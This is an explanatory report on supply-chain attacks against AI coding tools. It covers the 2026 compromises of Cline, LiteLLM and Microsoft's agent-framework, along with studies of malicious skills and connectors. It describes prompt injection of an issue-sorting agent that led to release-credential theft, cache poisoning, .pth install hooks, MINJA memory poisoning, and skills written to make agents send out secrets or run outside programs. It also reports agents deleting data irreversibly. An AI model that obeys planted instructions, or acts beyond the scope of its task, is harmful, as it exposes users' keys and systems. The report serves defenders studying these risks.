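# Supply-chain compromise of AI-driven tools: data leakage, automated sabotage and proposed mitigations

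## What AI-driven tools depend on and how compromise spreads

A typical program depends on libraries, build tools and hosted services that other people write and maintain, which together make up its software supply chain. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with one of these parts, and the change reaches everyone who relies on it through ordinary distribution. The best-known case predates today's AI tools. In 2020, Russian hackers inserted malicious code into updates for SolarWinds' network management product, Orion, and about 18,000 organisations received it. Those organisations were following the usual security advice to install updates from a supplier they knew.

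AI-driven tools have the same kind of supply chain as other software, plus some additional parts. An AI-driven tool, such as a coding assistant, is software in which a language model chooses or carries out actions. If it takes several steps by itself, using files, commands or network services, it is an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent, unlike a chatbot that only returns text, keeps state from one exchange to the next and changes its surroundings. A component is anything the tool depends on that someone else supplies.

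### From installation to a finished task

Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents in some detail how it works. Suppose a developer installs it, opens a project and asks it to fix the failing tests.

The developer starts by trusting the application, which Anthropic calls the "harness" to distinguish it from the model inside it. The harness supplies file access, command execution, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together. Developers can get it through npm, a public service for downloading JavaScript components, or through Anthropic's own installer. According to Anthropic, copies from its installer update themselves in the background, and the new version takes effect at the next start. Developers who use the installer are therefore also trusting future releases.

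The project also has its own packages, each of which may pull in others. Common package managers let a package run code during installation. Such code is an automatic hook, meaning it runs without the user calling it when someone installs a package or starts its language runtime. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents at run time, points out that agents treat installing packages as a routine step towards finishing a task. A harmless package can therefore bring in a malicious one, whose code runs before anyone has used the harmless package.

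Next the developer logs in, and the tool then depends on the model and the service that hosts it. Claude models are available from Anthropic or through supported third-party providers, such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry. The model runs on the provider's machines, so the developer cannot inspect it. Logging in also puts a secret on the developer's computer, such as a password, key or access token, that lets anyone who holds it act as its owner. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores its own secrets in the macOS Keychain when possible and relies on file permissions on Windows and Linux. The same computer often holds cloud keys and may also hold a publishing credential, which lets its holder release new versions of a component.

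According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the assistant starts each session by loading an instruction file, which sets out the project's conventions, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a memory file, where it saves notes for itself. The instruction file sits in the project, so if the developer copied the project from a public site, a stranger may have written the file.

Part of each skill also loads at this point. A skill is a downloadable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the model receives the name and description of every installed skill at startup and reads the full instructions only when a task seems to call for them. In Anthropic's example of a skill for filling in PDF forms, the model can run a script without reading it first.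 This saves processing, but it also means that a skill's script can run when neither the user nor the model has looked at it. Anthropic launched skills for its own products in October 2025. *Agent Skills* (Cano Gabarda, 2026) reports that many other agents accepted them by March 2026, which means a malicious skill can be used in more agents.

Connectors link the assistant to other services, such as a company's issue tracker, chat system or database, and give it tools or data. They most often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A project can list its connectors in a file that colleagues review, but Anthropic cautions that this file does not show every connector a session can load, since plug-ins and account settings can add more. A plug-in can bundle skills, connectors and hooks. These hooks run at set points in a session, such as when the assistant is waiting for input, and enabling the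 plug-in automatically merges them into the user's configuration.

The coding assistant runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again, and the model uses each result to choose its next step. Running the tests also executes the project's packages, so a request that looks like one action to the developer involves code written by many strangers.

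The last dependency is the build pipeline, the automated jobs (often called CI/CD) that test, package and release software. A supplier's pipeline produces the assistant, and customers can also run the assistant in their own pipelines, where no person watches each step. In these unattended runs, Claude Code can skip the check in which a user normally confirms that they trust a new codebase or connector. Pipelines often hold publishing credentials, and in early 2026 attackers used stolen publishing credentials to release malicious versions of the coding assistant Cline and of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models.

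NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint government guidance from March 2026, sorts components into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. A coding assistant's components need a more detailed breakdown.

| Component | What it supplies | When it takes effect | What can carry an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
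| Application | Work loop, file access, commands, permission checks | Every session; updates may arrive unasked | Code |
| Packages | Functions for the application and the project | At installation and whenever the program runs | Code |
| Model | The choice of the next action | Every step | Learned behaviour |
| Skills | Written procedures, often with scripts | Description at startup, the rest on demand | Text and code |
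| Connectors | Tools and data from other services | When a session loads or calls them | Text and code |
| Instruction files and memory | Project rules and saved notes | Start of each session | Text |
| Build pipeline | Testing, packaging and release | After a change to the source | Code, and text if an agent runs there |
| Hosted services | Model hosting, code hosting, marketplaces | Throughout | Code, text or altered responses |

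### Why a component gets the tool's permissions

An operating system grants permissions to user accounts and the programs they start, and it treats all code inside a program the same, regardless of who wrote it. The assistant runs under the developer's account, so it can do what the developer can. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A package that the assistant loads, or a plug-in script that it starts, normally runs under that account too. Anthropic therefore classes plug-ins and marketplaces as "highly trusted components". Kapner (2026) writes in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that an installed plug-in can access the terminal, local files and environment variables, where developers commonly keep keys.

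In Manual mode, Claude Code requires the user's approval before it edits a file or runs a command that could modify the system. In auto mode, a separate model reviews actions in the user's place. These permission checks apply to actions that the assistant's model proposes, so they don't cover what a plug-in hook's code does once it has started. Approving a command also approves whatever code it runs. A developer who gets tired of prompts and permanently allows the project's test command therefore also allows any later changes to the test script. A sandbox, which confines commands to chosen files and network addresses, limits what compromised code can reach when it is switched on.

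Anthropic screens some plug-ins before they acquire these powers. According to its current documentation, it curates an official marketplace and runs automated safety screening on plug-ins for a second, community marketplace. Judged against that documentation, Kapner's description of a marketplace with no centralised vetting seems too strong. However, anyone can host their own marketplace, and Anthropic says that it cannot verify that plug-ins work as intended. Screening also does not reduce the permissions of a plug-in that passes.

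A compromise spreads beyond one computer through the secrets stored on it. Malicious code that obtains a publishing credential can release an infected version of the victim's own package. It then steals credentials from users who install that version and uses them to infect more packages. Shai-Hulud, a self-replicating program that appeared in September 2025, spread through more than 500 npm packages in this way. This process does not require an AI tool, but an AI assistant increases what an attacker gains from each theft because the account it runs under can often reach source code, cloud keys and, through connectors, a company's internal records.

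### Text as a second route

A conventional program may display or store a sentence from an error message, but unless the program has a flaw, the sentence cannot make it send a file somewhere. A language model, by contrast, produces its next action from a single body of text, the context window, which holds the conversation, file contents, command output, the instruction file, saved notes and any loaded skills. No hard boundary inside that text separates what the user asked for from what the assistant happened to read. Prompt injection exploits this with text that the model reads as data but follows as an instruction.

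Yang and colleagues give a notation for a tool call that helps to locate the difference between the two routes:

Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)

T is the tool, θ (theta) the arguments the agent passes to it, and C the context in which it runs, including credentials and reachable resources. The call returns an output o and has side effects Δ (delta), such as a changed file or a sent message. An attack through code alters T, whereas an attack through text can change only θ, for example the name of the file to read or the address to send it to, and leave T and C as the developer approved them. In that case, a digital signature on the tool would still verify and a malware scanner would find nothing, because the tool itself is unchanged.

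Planted text is less reliable than a malicious installation script, which runs on any machine that permits such scripts. The text works only if the model follows it, and the same sentence may succeed against one model and fail against another. But planted text can persist in an agent's memory. Dong and colleagues devised an attack called MINJA, in which an attacker with no access to an agent's memory store plants false records in it by asking the agent questions. Chu cites a 98.2% success rate for getting the records into memory, and Yang and colleagues cite an average of 76.8% for the attack as a whole. The gap is consistent with some records being stored but failing to steer the model. These are experimental results and do not measure how often anyone tries the attack against working products.

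Text also widens the supply chain, because it need not come from a component the developer picked. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has to book a hotel in Berlin. It searches the web, finds a blog post promising a corporate discount, and downloads a Python library that the post recommends. The blog has become a supplier, and the library runs with the agent's permissions. Traditional software is more predictable, though somewhat less so than Yang and colleagues suggest. They say its dependencies resolve to one specific file before deployment, but many ordinary projects accept any recent version of a package, so the exact version isn't known until installation. Even those projects have a list of package names, whereas nobody can list in advance every page an agent will read.

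### Two meanings of "AI-enabled"

The phrase "AI-enabled attack" covers two largely unrelated situations. In one, attackers use AI to find weaknesses, write malicious code or run an operation. In the other, the victim's AI tool is the target or the means of causing harm.

Chu briefly mentions an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed as the first orchestrated by AI. The attackers used AI to carry out the campaign, and the victims did not need to have any AI tools. Chu nonetheless counts it, alongside a flaw in a browser extension, as confirmation that attackers exploit the tools and ecosystem of agents, which shows how easily attacks that use AI are confused with attacks on AI tools.

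In a malicious connector attack, the AI tool is only the target. The connector Chu describes looks like any other, but its tool descriptions contain hidden instructions, and an agent that reads them sends out sensitive data. The attacker does not need AI for this, because a person can write the descriptions by hand.

Morris II, an experimental worm by Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, makes an AI assistant both the target of an attack and the means of spreading it. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, a crafted message induces an email assistant to disclose material from its context and to forward the message to other assistants, using the mail tools it is authorised to use. The attacker uses the victim's AI and does not supply any. Cohen and colleagues built the worm as a demonstration, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not how well it would spread in the wild.

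### Leakage, sabotage and accident

Most of the harm from a compromised tool is either data leakage or automated sabotage. Data leakage occurs when secrets, source code or private records reach someone not entitled to them. Automated sabotage occurs when a compromised tool damages data, code or decisions without a person directing each step. In the example above, a malicious skill causes leakage if it has the assistant copy the developer's cloud keys to an outside server, and sabotage if it has the assistant delete a database or quietly remove a security check from the code it is repairing.

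Leaks and destructive actions can also happen without an attacker. A developer who tells the assistant to commit everything may accidentally publish a file of keys, which are then just as exposed as if they had been stolen. An assistant may also delete a database because it misunderstood the request, which is an ordinary software fault. Yang and colleagues discuss attacks that hijack an agent's authority alongside tests by Ruan and colleagues, who ran agents in an emulated environment and found that they often misjudged the side effects of valid tool calls, with results that included irreversible deletion of data. The outcome for the owner is the same whether the cause is a fault or an attack, but the remedy differs. A clearer instruction may prevent the next misunderstanding but will not remove a malicious skill.

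To decide which of these has happened, an investigator must therefore trace the action back to whatever prompted it. Claude Code helps to some extent, because it saves each message, tool use and result in a plain-text file on the user's computer, where the investigator can look for a planted instruction just before the damage. That file also creates a risk, because it may contain any secret the assistant displayed, and malicious code running under the same account can read it. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it and can restore the earlier version. These snapshots cannot undo changes to databases, deployments and other remote systems, and restoring a file does not make a leaked key secret again.

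## Malicious releases of AI tools and their packages

A developer releases a new version of a package on npm, or on PyPI, the main registry for Python, by uploading a file with a publishing credential. The registry checks that the credential is valid for that package, but it does not normally check that the file matches the project's public source code or that the uploader is the credential's rightful owner. An attacker who obtains the credential can therefore release a version under the project's real name, and anyone whose settings select the newest version receives it as a normal update.

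The attacker still needs the new version to run, which automatic hooks can trigger. On npm, the hook is usually an installation script. In Python, it can be a file ending in .pth. Each time Python starts, it looks for these files in the folder of installed packages and executes any line in them that begins with the word "import". These files have legitimate uses, but a malicious package can include one whose code runs even if no program in that environment uses the package.

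In 2026 attackers released unauthorised versions of three AI components: the coding assistant Cline in February, the LiteLLM library in March and Microsoft's agent-framework in November. The owners of all three say their source code repositories were not compromised. Reading all the source code on GitHub before updating would not have revealed the attacks, because the attackers had changed only the packages on the registry.

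### Cline, February 2026

Cline is an open-source tool that most people use as a code editor extension, though it also has a command-line version on npm. On 21 December 2025, its developers began using an AI agent for some of their support work. Whenever someone opened an issue (a public bug report or request) on Cline's GitHub page, an automated job started Claude to read it and respond. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, explains that the job accepted issues from any GitHub user and let Claude run shell commands.

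The job also copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt, which left it open to prompt injection. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, noticed this in late December and later published his findings in *Clinejection*, under the name adnanthekhan. He tested the flaw on a copy of Cline's repository, using an issue title containing an instruction to install a package he controlled. Claude installed the package in every attempt, and its installation script ran before Claude could inspect it.

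An attacker who got this far would still have been limited to a job that could read the repository and write to issues but could not change Cline's code. The only important secret the job could directly access was a key for Anthropic's service. The attacker could, however, get from this job to the release secrets through a cache. GitHub's build service lets jobs store downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again, and all jobs on a project's main branch share this cache, even those not configured to use it. Cline's nightly release job took its packages from the cache. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the issue-sorting job and the release job looked for them under the same name.

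The shared cache's only protection was that overwriting an existing entry required a permission the issue-sorting job lacked. GitHub weakened this protection in November 2025, when it stopped clearing oversized caches once every 24 hours and began deleting the least recently used entries as soon as a project's cache passed 10 gigabytes. An attacker could then fill the cache with junk to push out the genuine entries within minutes, and save tampered packages under the same names. The release job would load these packages at about 2 am UTC and run them with access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

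These credentials were for nightly test builds, but they could also publish ordinary releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which carry Cline's editor extension, tie a token to the publisher, so a token for the test extension can also release the main one. npm ties a token to a package, and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release. Cline later told Khan that production releases had required a maintainer's approval, which helped reduce the exposure. But that approval was a step in Cline's own pipeline, and someone with a token can bypass the pipeline by uploading directly to the registry.

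Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, got no substantive answer, and disclosed the flaw publicly on 9 February. Cline removed the issue-sorting job within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the editor extensions correctly, but for npm its staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. According to Rizwan, they checked npm's organisation-level page, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token was not listed there.

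On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed the warning on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all earlier tokens. Testing the old npm token would have shown whether it still worked. Cline has since added this kind of test to its procedure and acknowledged to Khan that he had been right.

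At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 am and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later, so users were exposed for about eight hours. Reports usually put the number of downloads at about 4,000. The title of *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* treats each download as a separate machine, which probably overstates the number of people affected, since a single build pipeline can download the same version many times.

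The attacker's only changes were a new version number and an installation script that put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. The main program file was byte-for-byte identical to the one in the previous release. Cline calls the payload benign and says that no one accessed user data. Endor Labs, a security company quoted by The Hacker News (2026), also rated the impact as low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service. That seems a fair description of what the script did, but the incident as a whole is less reassuring, because the same token could have released a program that stole passwords, and users of version 2.3.0 ended up with a second agent they had not asked for.

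Nobody has shown publicly how the attacker got the token, but the issue-sorting agent is the most likely route. Khan found that Cline's nightly release job had failed several times between 31 January and 3 February, in a way typical of a tool he had written and published to demonstrate cache attacks. If the attacker stole the secrets then, they also held the tokens for the editor extensions for about a week before Cline replaced them. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs, so a malicious extension update could have done far more damage than the npm release. Cline's audit found no unauthorised version of the extensions.

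SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the exact method of theft has not been publicly confirmed, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection. *A GitHub Issue Title* states more definitely that an unknown person found Khan's demonstration in his test repository and used it against Cline, but it is a weaker source. It says that Cline discovered its mistake on 11 February and replaced the credentials again, which is hard to reconcile with the same token publishing a package on 17 February.

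### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

Because LiteLLM works with many model providers, the machines that run it often hold keys for several of them. PyPI serves roughly 3 million downloads of it a day. Many people have LiteLLM without having chosen it, because agent frameworks and connectors install it as a dependency.

The attack seems to have started with Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline to check for known weaknesses. An automated bot had attacked Trivy's repository earlier. On 19 March, according to an incident responder writing on HackerNoon, a group called TeamPCP redirected Trivy's version tags to code that stole secrets. A tag is a label that points to one state of a project's code, and anyone with enough access to the project can move it. Pipelines that requested Trivy by its tag therefore ran the attackers' code on their next job,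 even though their own settings had not changed.

A scanner is an attractive target because it has to run inside the pipeline, where the secrets are. TeamPCP exploited this. According to Datadog Security Labs, its campaign passed through Trivy, npm, Aqua Security's internal GitHub and another security company, Checkmarx, before it reached PyPI and LiteLLM on 24 March. Three days later it compromised telnyx, a package for telephone services.

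LiteLLM's maintainers write in *Security Update* (2026) that they "believe" the compromise came from Trivy, and that the attacker may have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account and uploaded the packages directly, bypassing the official pipeline. They hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate, and the investigation was still open at the end of March. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, which reposts an analysis by the security company Snyk, treats the Trivy route as established. The timing and the attackers' other targets make that route likely, but the maintainers' more cautious wording better fits the evidence they had published.

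The first malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 followed within 13 minutes, according to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Both stole the same kinds of secrets, including cloud keys, database passwords and the keys for logging in to other machines, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file for LiteLLM's gateway, a server that passes requests on to model providers, so it ran only when something loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 kept this code and added a .pth file, so that starting Python for any purpose was enough to trigger the attack.

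This change reached more victims, but it may also have exposed the attack. Trend Micro reports that a bug in the malware kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. A .pth hook is prone to this because any copy of Python it starts runs the hook again, and so on until the computer runs out of memory. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits the discovery to Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch. Trend Micro concludes that without the bug the attackers would still be collecting secrets unnoticed. This is probably too pessimistic, since automated scanners spotted the agent-framework attack in November within minutes and without a crash. However, even with the bug, nobody reported the LiteLLM attack for over an hour.

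#### How long the versions were available

Accounts of how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available differ by more than two hours. LiteLLM's maintainers say the versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which blocked further downloads. PyPI (2026) gives a total of 2 hours 32 minutes, with 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes from that report to quarantine. Red Sky Alliance gives about three hours, with quarantine at about 13:38 UTC.

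PyPI's figures and the 40 minutes can't both be right if they measure the same thing. Forty minutes from 10:39 would have ended before anyone reported the package. The download counts don't resolve this discrepancy. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute and that 40 to 50% of those installations use the newest version. At that rate, there would be more than 100,000 installations of the malicious versions in two and a half hours. InfoQ reports over 40,000 downloads, which would take between 45 minutes and an hour at the same rate, but it refers to "a compromised version" and may be counting only one of the two.

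PyPI's figure probably deserves the most weight because PyPI carried out the quarantine. For checking old logs, the widest window is safest. LiteLLM's maintainers ask anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check whether they received a bad version, although that period extends well past the end of their own 40-minute window.

#### Why the official Docker image escaped

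LiteLLM distributes its gateway as an official Docker image, a snapshot of the program together with everything it needs to run. Users of that image were safe when version 1.82.7 was uploaded to PyPI, because nothing in the image downloaded the newest LiteLLM from there. The image is built from a list that fixes each dependency to an exact version, a practice called pinning.

Docker itself gave no protection. Developers who built their own images that day and installed LiteLLM without specifying a version could have included the malicious release. Such an image would carry the malware to every machine that ran it, even long after PyPI had removed the package. Pinning worked here because the maintainers had chosen their versions before the attack. A developer who updated the pinned versions while the malicious release was available, and chose 1.82.8, would have pinned the malware.

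Developers who did not install LiteLLM directly were in a harder position. If an agent framework depended on LiteLLM without pinning its version, a new installation of that framework could fetch the malicious release even though LiteLLM was not in the developer's own list of dependencies.

### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

Agent Framework is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents. Python users can install it through agent-framework, a small package that mainly installs the other packages containing the toolkit's code. The package has about 192,000 downloads a month, far fewer than LiteLLM, but its users build agents for companies, and many of them work on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

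SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) gives the order of events on 17 November in UTC:

- At 20:35 someone published version 1.26.1 with a program that stole credentials.
- At 20:57 SafeDep's scanner flagged it.
- At 21:08, with 1.26.1 no longer on offer, version 1.26.2 appeared with the same program under new file names.
- At 21:12 SafeDep's scanner flagged 1.26.2, and PyPI removed it soon afterwards.

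SafeDep sells malware detection and is reporting on its own speed, but other accounts broadly agree with it. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* says that PyPI quarantined 1.26.1 after 31 minutes and removed 1.26.2 about eight minutes after its upload. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* says that the exposure ended at roughly 21:20.

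The gap between the two uploads matters more than how long either release was available. About two minutes after PyPI blocked 1.26.1, the attacker released 1.26.2. The quarantine had removed a file but left the attacker able to publish, so the defenders had to start again. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* reports that 1.26.2 restored one of Microsoft's original files and moved the hook into a new one, which made the change harder to spot.

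Both versions used a .pth file, so the program ran every time Python started. It immediately moved itself into a separate background process, so a test run or build showed no delay. It also left a marker that made further copies of Python skip the hook, which would prevent the runaway chain of processes that crashed the systems of LiteLLM's victims. Both releases still brought in Microsoft's genuine code, so the framework worked as usual.

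#### Requests for new tokens

The program first collected environment variables with names such as TOKEN or SECRET, the environments of up to 300 other running processes, and the credential files of common developer tools. It then requested more data.

Many companies have a build machine or job prove its identity to the cloud service and receive a short-lived token, so that they don't have to store permanent cloud keys on the machine. This leaves less for a thief to find. But code running inside the job shares the job's identity, so it can also request a token. The malicious versions tried this with Azure and with Microsoft's build service, Azure DevOps, and version 1.26.2 also tried it with GitHub's build service.

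Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request such tokens "is itself a credential". Replacing every stored password is therefore not enough, because it does not cancel tokens the cloud has already issued. Victims also have to review what each build job may request. Analysts found code that tries to obtain such tokens, but it is not known whether Azure or GitHub issued any to the attacker.

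#### Microsoft's account and what it leaves open

Microsoft's own account, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), published on 25 November, confirms that someone uploaded versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 without authorisation and that both stole credentials. Taylor says that Microsoft's other Agent Framework packages for Python were not affected. Microsoft had also taken the source repository offline as a precaution, although it never contained the malicious code. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that at the end of November the company still could not say when the repository would reopen.

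Taylor does not explain how the attacker obtained the right to publish. SafeDep found that PyPI listed a second maintainer for agent-framework alongside Microsoft, and that this account had joined PyPI on the day of the attack. SafeDep infers that this account uploaded both versions, but PyPI does not show who uploaded a file, and it is unclear how a new account could have become a maintainer. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves* (2026) reports a different explanation from the company OX Security, that 1.26.2 came from the official account associated with Microsoft's project. The two explanations could describe different stages of one intrusion, for instance if the attacker used a stolen Microsoft login to add the new maintainer, but nobody has published evidence for that.

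On 18 November the new account could still publish to five related packages, four of which install together with agent-framework. Version 1.26.0, the last clean release, accepts any version of those four below 2.0. A developer who followed the standard advice and pinned agent-framework to 1.26.0 could therefore still have received a malicious release of one of the four. None of the five had a new release between 12 November and SafeDep's check on 18 November, so this remained only a possibility. Pinning a single package leaves its dependencies free to change. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package in a project. Taylor lists builds without a pin or lock file among those at risk, and a lock file from the previous week would have kept the project on a clean version. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* therefore seems mistaken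 in claiming that lock files would not have helped against this attack.

The number of victims is also unknown. TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads from the package's usual download rate and the length of the attack, but its own figures of 287 downloads per hour over 39 minutes give closer to 190. Both numbers are only guesses based on averages, because PyPI's public totals cover the whole project. Even a small number of victims could be serious, because build pipelines constantly reinstall packages and, as Aikido points out, the program could access whatever the affected job could.

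ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* recommends using pip, Python's package installer, to check which version is installed. But pip is a Python program, so using it on an infected machine would run the hook again. One of the firms in Help Net Security's report advises isolating a machine that had either version before running Python or pip on it. Looking for the .pth files with the operating system's own tools avoids running the hook. Taylor names the files and tells users who had either version to rebuild from a clean image rather than roll back to the older version in place.

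### Comparing the three incidents

| | Cline | LiteLLM | agent-framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Probably prompt injection of an issue-sorting agent, then a shared build cache | Probably secrets stolen through Trivy | Unknown; a new maintainer account appeared that day |
| Trigger | Installation | Loading the gateway file in 1.82.7; any start of Python in 1.82.8 | Any start of Python |
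| Effect | Installed OpenClaw | Stole secrets | Stole secrets and requested new tokens |
| Time to removal | About 8 hours | 40 minutes (LiteLLM), 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) or about 3 hours (Red Sky Alliance) | 31 minutes for 1.26.1, about 8 minutes for 1.26.2 |
| Still unproven | Who published 2.3.0 and how they got the token | The link to Trivy and how the attacker gained the right to publish | How the attacker gained access, whether any token requests succeeded, how many users were affected |

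The Cline attacker was probably the only one who needed an AI tool to get in. Prompt injection let anyone with a GitHub account run commands in Cline's pipeline, which Rizwan calls "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The attacks on LiteLLM and agent-framework would have worked against any popular Python package. They are connected with AI through what the victims had on their machines, such as keys for model providers and for the cloud accounts in which agents run.

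How long a malicious release stays available is a poor guide to how much damage it does. Cline's unauthorised release was available the longest but did the least harm, because whoever published it chose a mild payload. A program that steals secrets needs only a few seconds on any machine that installs it. Removing a package from the registry stops new victims from downloading it there but does not help those who have already installed it. Taylor warns that copies can survive in container images, company mirrors and package installers' caches, and that later builds may reinstall them.

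In two of the incidents, the attacker could still publish after the defenders had begun to respond. Someone used one of Cline's tokens eight days after Cline believed it had revoked them, and the attacker on agent-framework uploaded a new version within minutes of another being removed. Microsoft had faced a similar attack in May. According to the security company StepSecurity, an attacker used real publishing credentials to upload three malicious versions of durabletask, another official Microsoft package, in 35 minutes, without touching the project's build pipeline. StepSecurity later found that the same contributor's compromised account had been used in another attack. SafeDep sees no evidence that the May and November incidents are connected.

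Defenders therefore need to revoke the attacker's publishing access when they remove the malicious version, and then confirm that the old credential no longer works. Cline now tests the credential directly instead of relying on a dashboard. It has also replaced long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases only from an approved build job. For agent-framework, outsiders cannot easily verify even the first step. PyPI's upload records would show which account released the two versions, but as of 18 November neither PyPI nor Microsoft had published those records.

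## Malicious skills, connectors and instruction files

An attacker who writes a new skill or connector needs only an account on a marketplace with loose publishing rules, whereas the attackers who released malicious versions of Cline, LiteLLM and agent-framework needed the right to publish under someone else's name. People are also publishing skills too fast for anyone to review them all by hand. According to the security company Snyk, submissions of new skills rose from fewer than 50 a day in mid-January 2026 to more than 500 by early February. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports more than a million skills on one registry, skills.sh.

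### When each component can change an agent's actions

Agents load skills in stages. The descriptions go into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before any user request. A malicious description can therefore influence every session, even if the agent never uses the skill. The agent loads the skill's main file on demand, and that file may refer to further documents or scripts. Harmful text in one of those takes effect only if a task leads the agent there.

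A connector first affects the agent through the names and descriptions of its tools, which the model compares with the task to decide which tool to call. The tool's reply can then influence the agent's next step. The connector is also a program, so its code can do harm during a call without showing the model anything suspicious.

A project's instruction file takes effect without a matching task or a tool call, so anyone who can change it can influence all the agent's work in that project.

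Many defences against prompt injection try to stop a model from obeying instructions in data, such as an email or a web page. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that these defences are a poor fit for skills, because a skill consists of instructions that the user installed for the agent to follow. The model instead has to judge which of those instructions the user would want. In one of their examples, a skill for editing presentations includes a rule to upload a copy of every changed file to a "central server". This is a routine backup if the user's company runs the server, but data theft if a stranger does.

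### Malicious scripts and harmful instructions

A reviewer can read the harmful commands in a malicious script, and a scanner can search for them, but a harmful instruction may contain no code. It describes a result in ordinary language, such as sending a record of the computer's settings to a monitoring service, and the agent writes and runs a program to achieve it. The malicious code then exists only on the victim's machine. The model may misunderstand or refuse the instruction, as it may with any planted text.

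Schmotz and colleagues tested both kinds of attack with a benchmark called Skill-Inject. Each of its 202 cases pairs a task with a malicious addition to one of 23 skills. In 76 cases the addition is plainly harmful, such as deleting files or encrypting them for ransom. In the other 126 it could be legitimate in some settings, like the backup rule. The researchers ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in each company's own coding agent. These three models were current when the paper appeared in February 2026.

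Agents carried out the ambiguous instructions in between 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases. These figures overstate the failures somewhat, because an agent without information about company policy cannot determine that a backup is forbidden. A fairer test puts a rule against the action in the system prompt, which reduced the average rate across three models from 46.8% to 26.1%. With the rule still in place, the rate rose to 43.7% when the attacker also controlled one sentence of the skill's description. The description reaches the model before the task does, which may be why it can offset the rule.

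The plainly harmful instructions have no such ambiguity, and the models differed much more in how often they followed them. Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5%, Opus 4.5 15.9%, GPT-5.2 18.3% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3%. The position of the instruction in the file also mattered. When the researchers tried five positions and counted a success in any of them, GPT-5.2's rate was 38.9%, although that test used a different set of instructions.

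Moving the attack from plain text into a script raised its success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% in the ambiguous cases and from 53.7% to 62.8% in the clearly harmful ones. In many cases the agent ran the script without reading it. The paper's text describes an average gain of over 30 percentage points, but its results show gains of 18 and 9.

#### Skills with no code

In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 skills that contain no code and present the harmful step as a compliance rule. Six were meant to make the agent send the computer's environment variables, where developers often keep keys, to an outside server, and six to make it download and run an outside program. The researchers combined each skill with 50 ordinary programming tasks, giving 600 cases, and tested these on three models in three agents. They counted a theft as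 complete only if their server received the targeted secrets, and an execution only if the outside program ran. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

| Model | Secrets sent: OpenClaw | Secrets sent: Claude Code | Secrets sent: Codex | Program run: OpenClaw | Program run: Claude Code | Program run: Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0 | 43.7 | 77.7 | 39.7 | 5.3 | 46.7 |
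| GLM-5 | 56.7 | 37.7 | 63.0 | 52.3 | 2.7 | 22.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28.0 | 42.0 | 38.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 | 61.7 |

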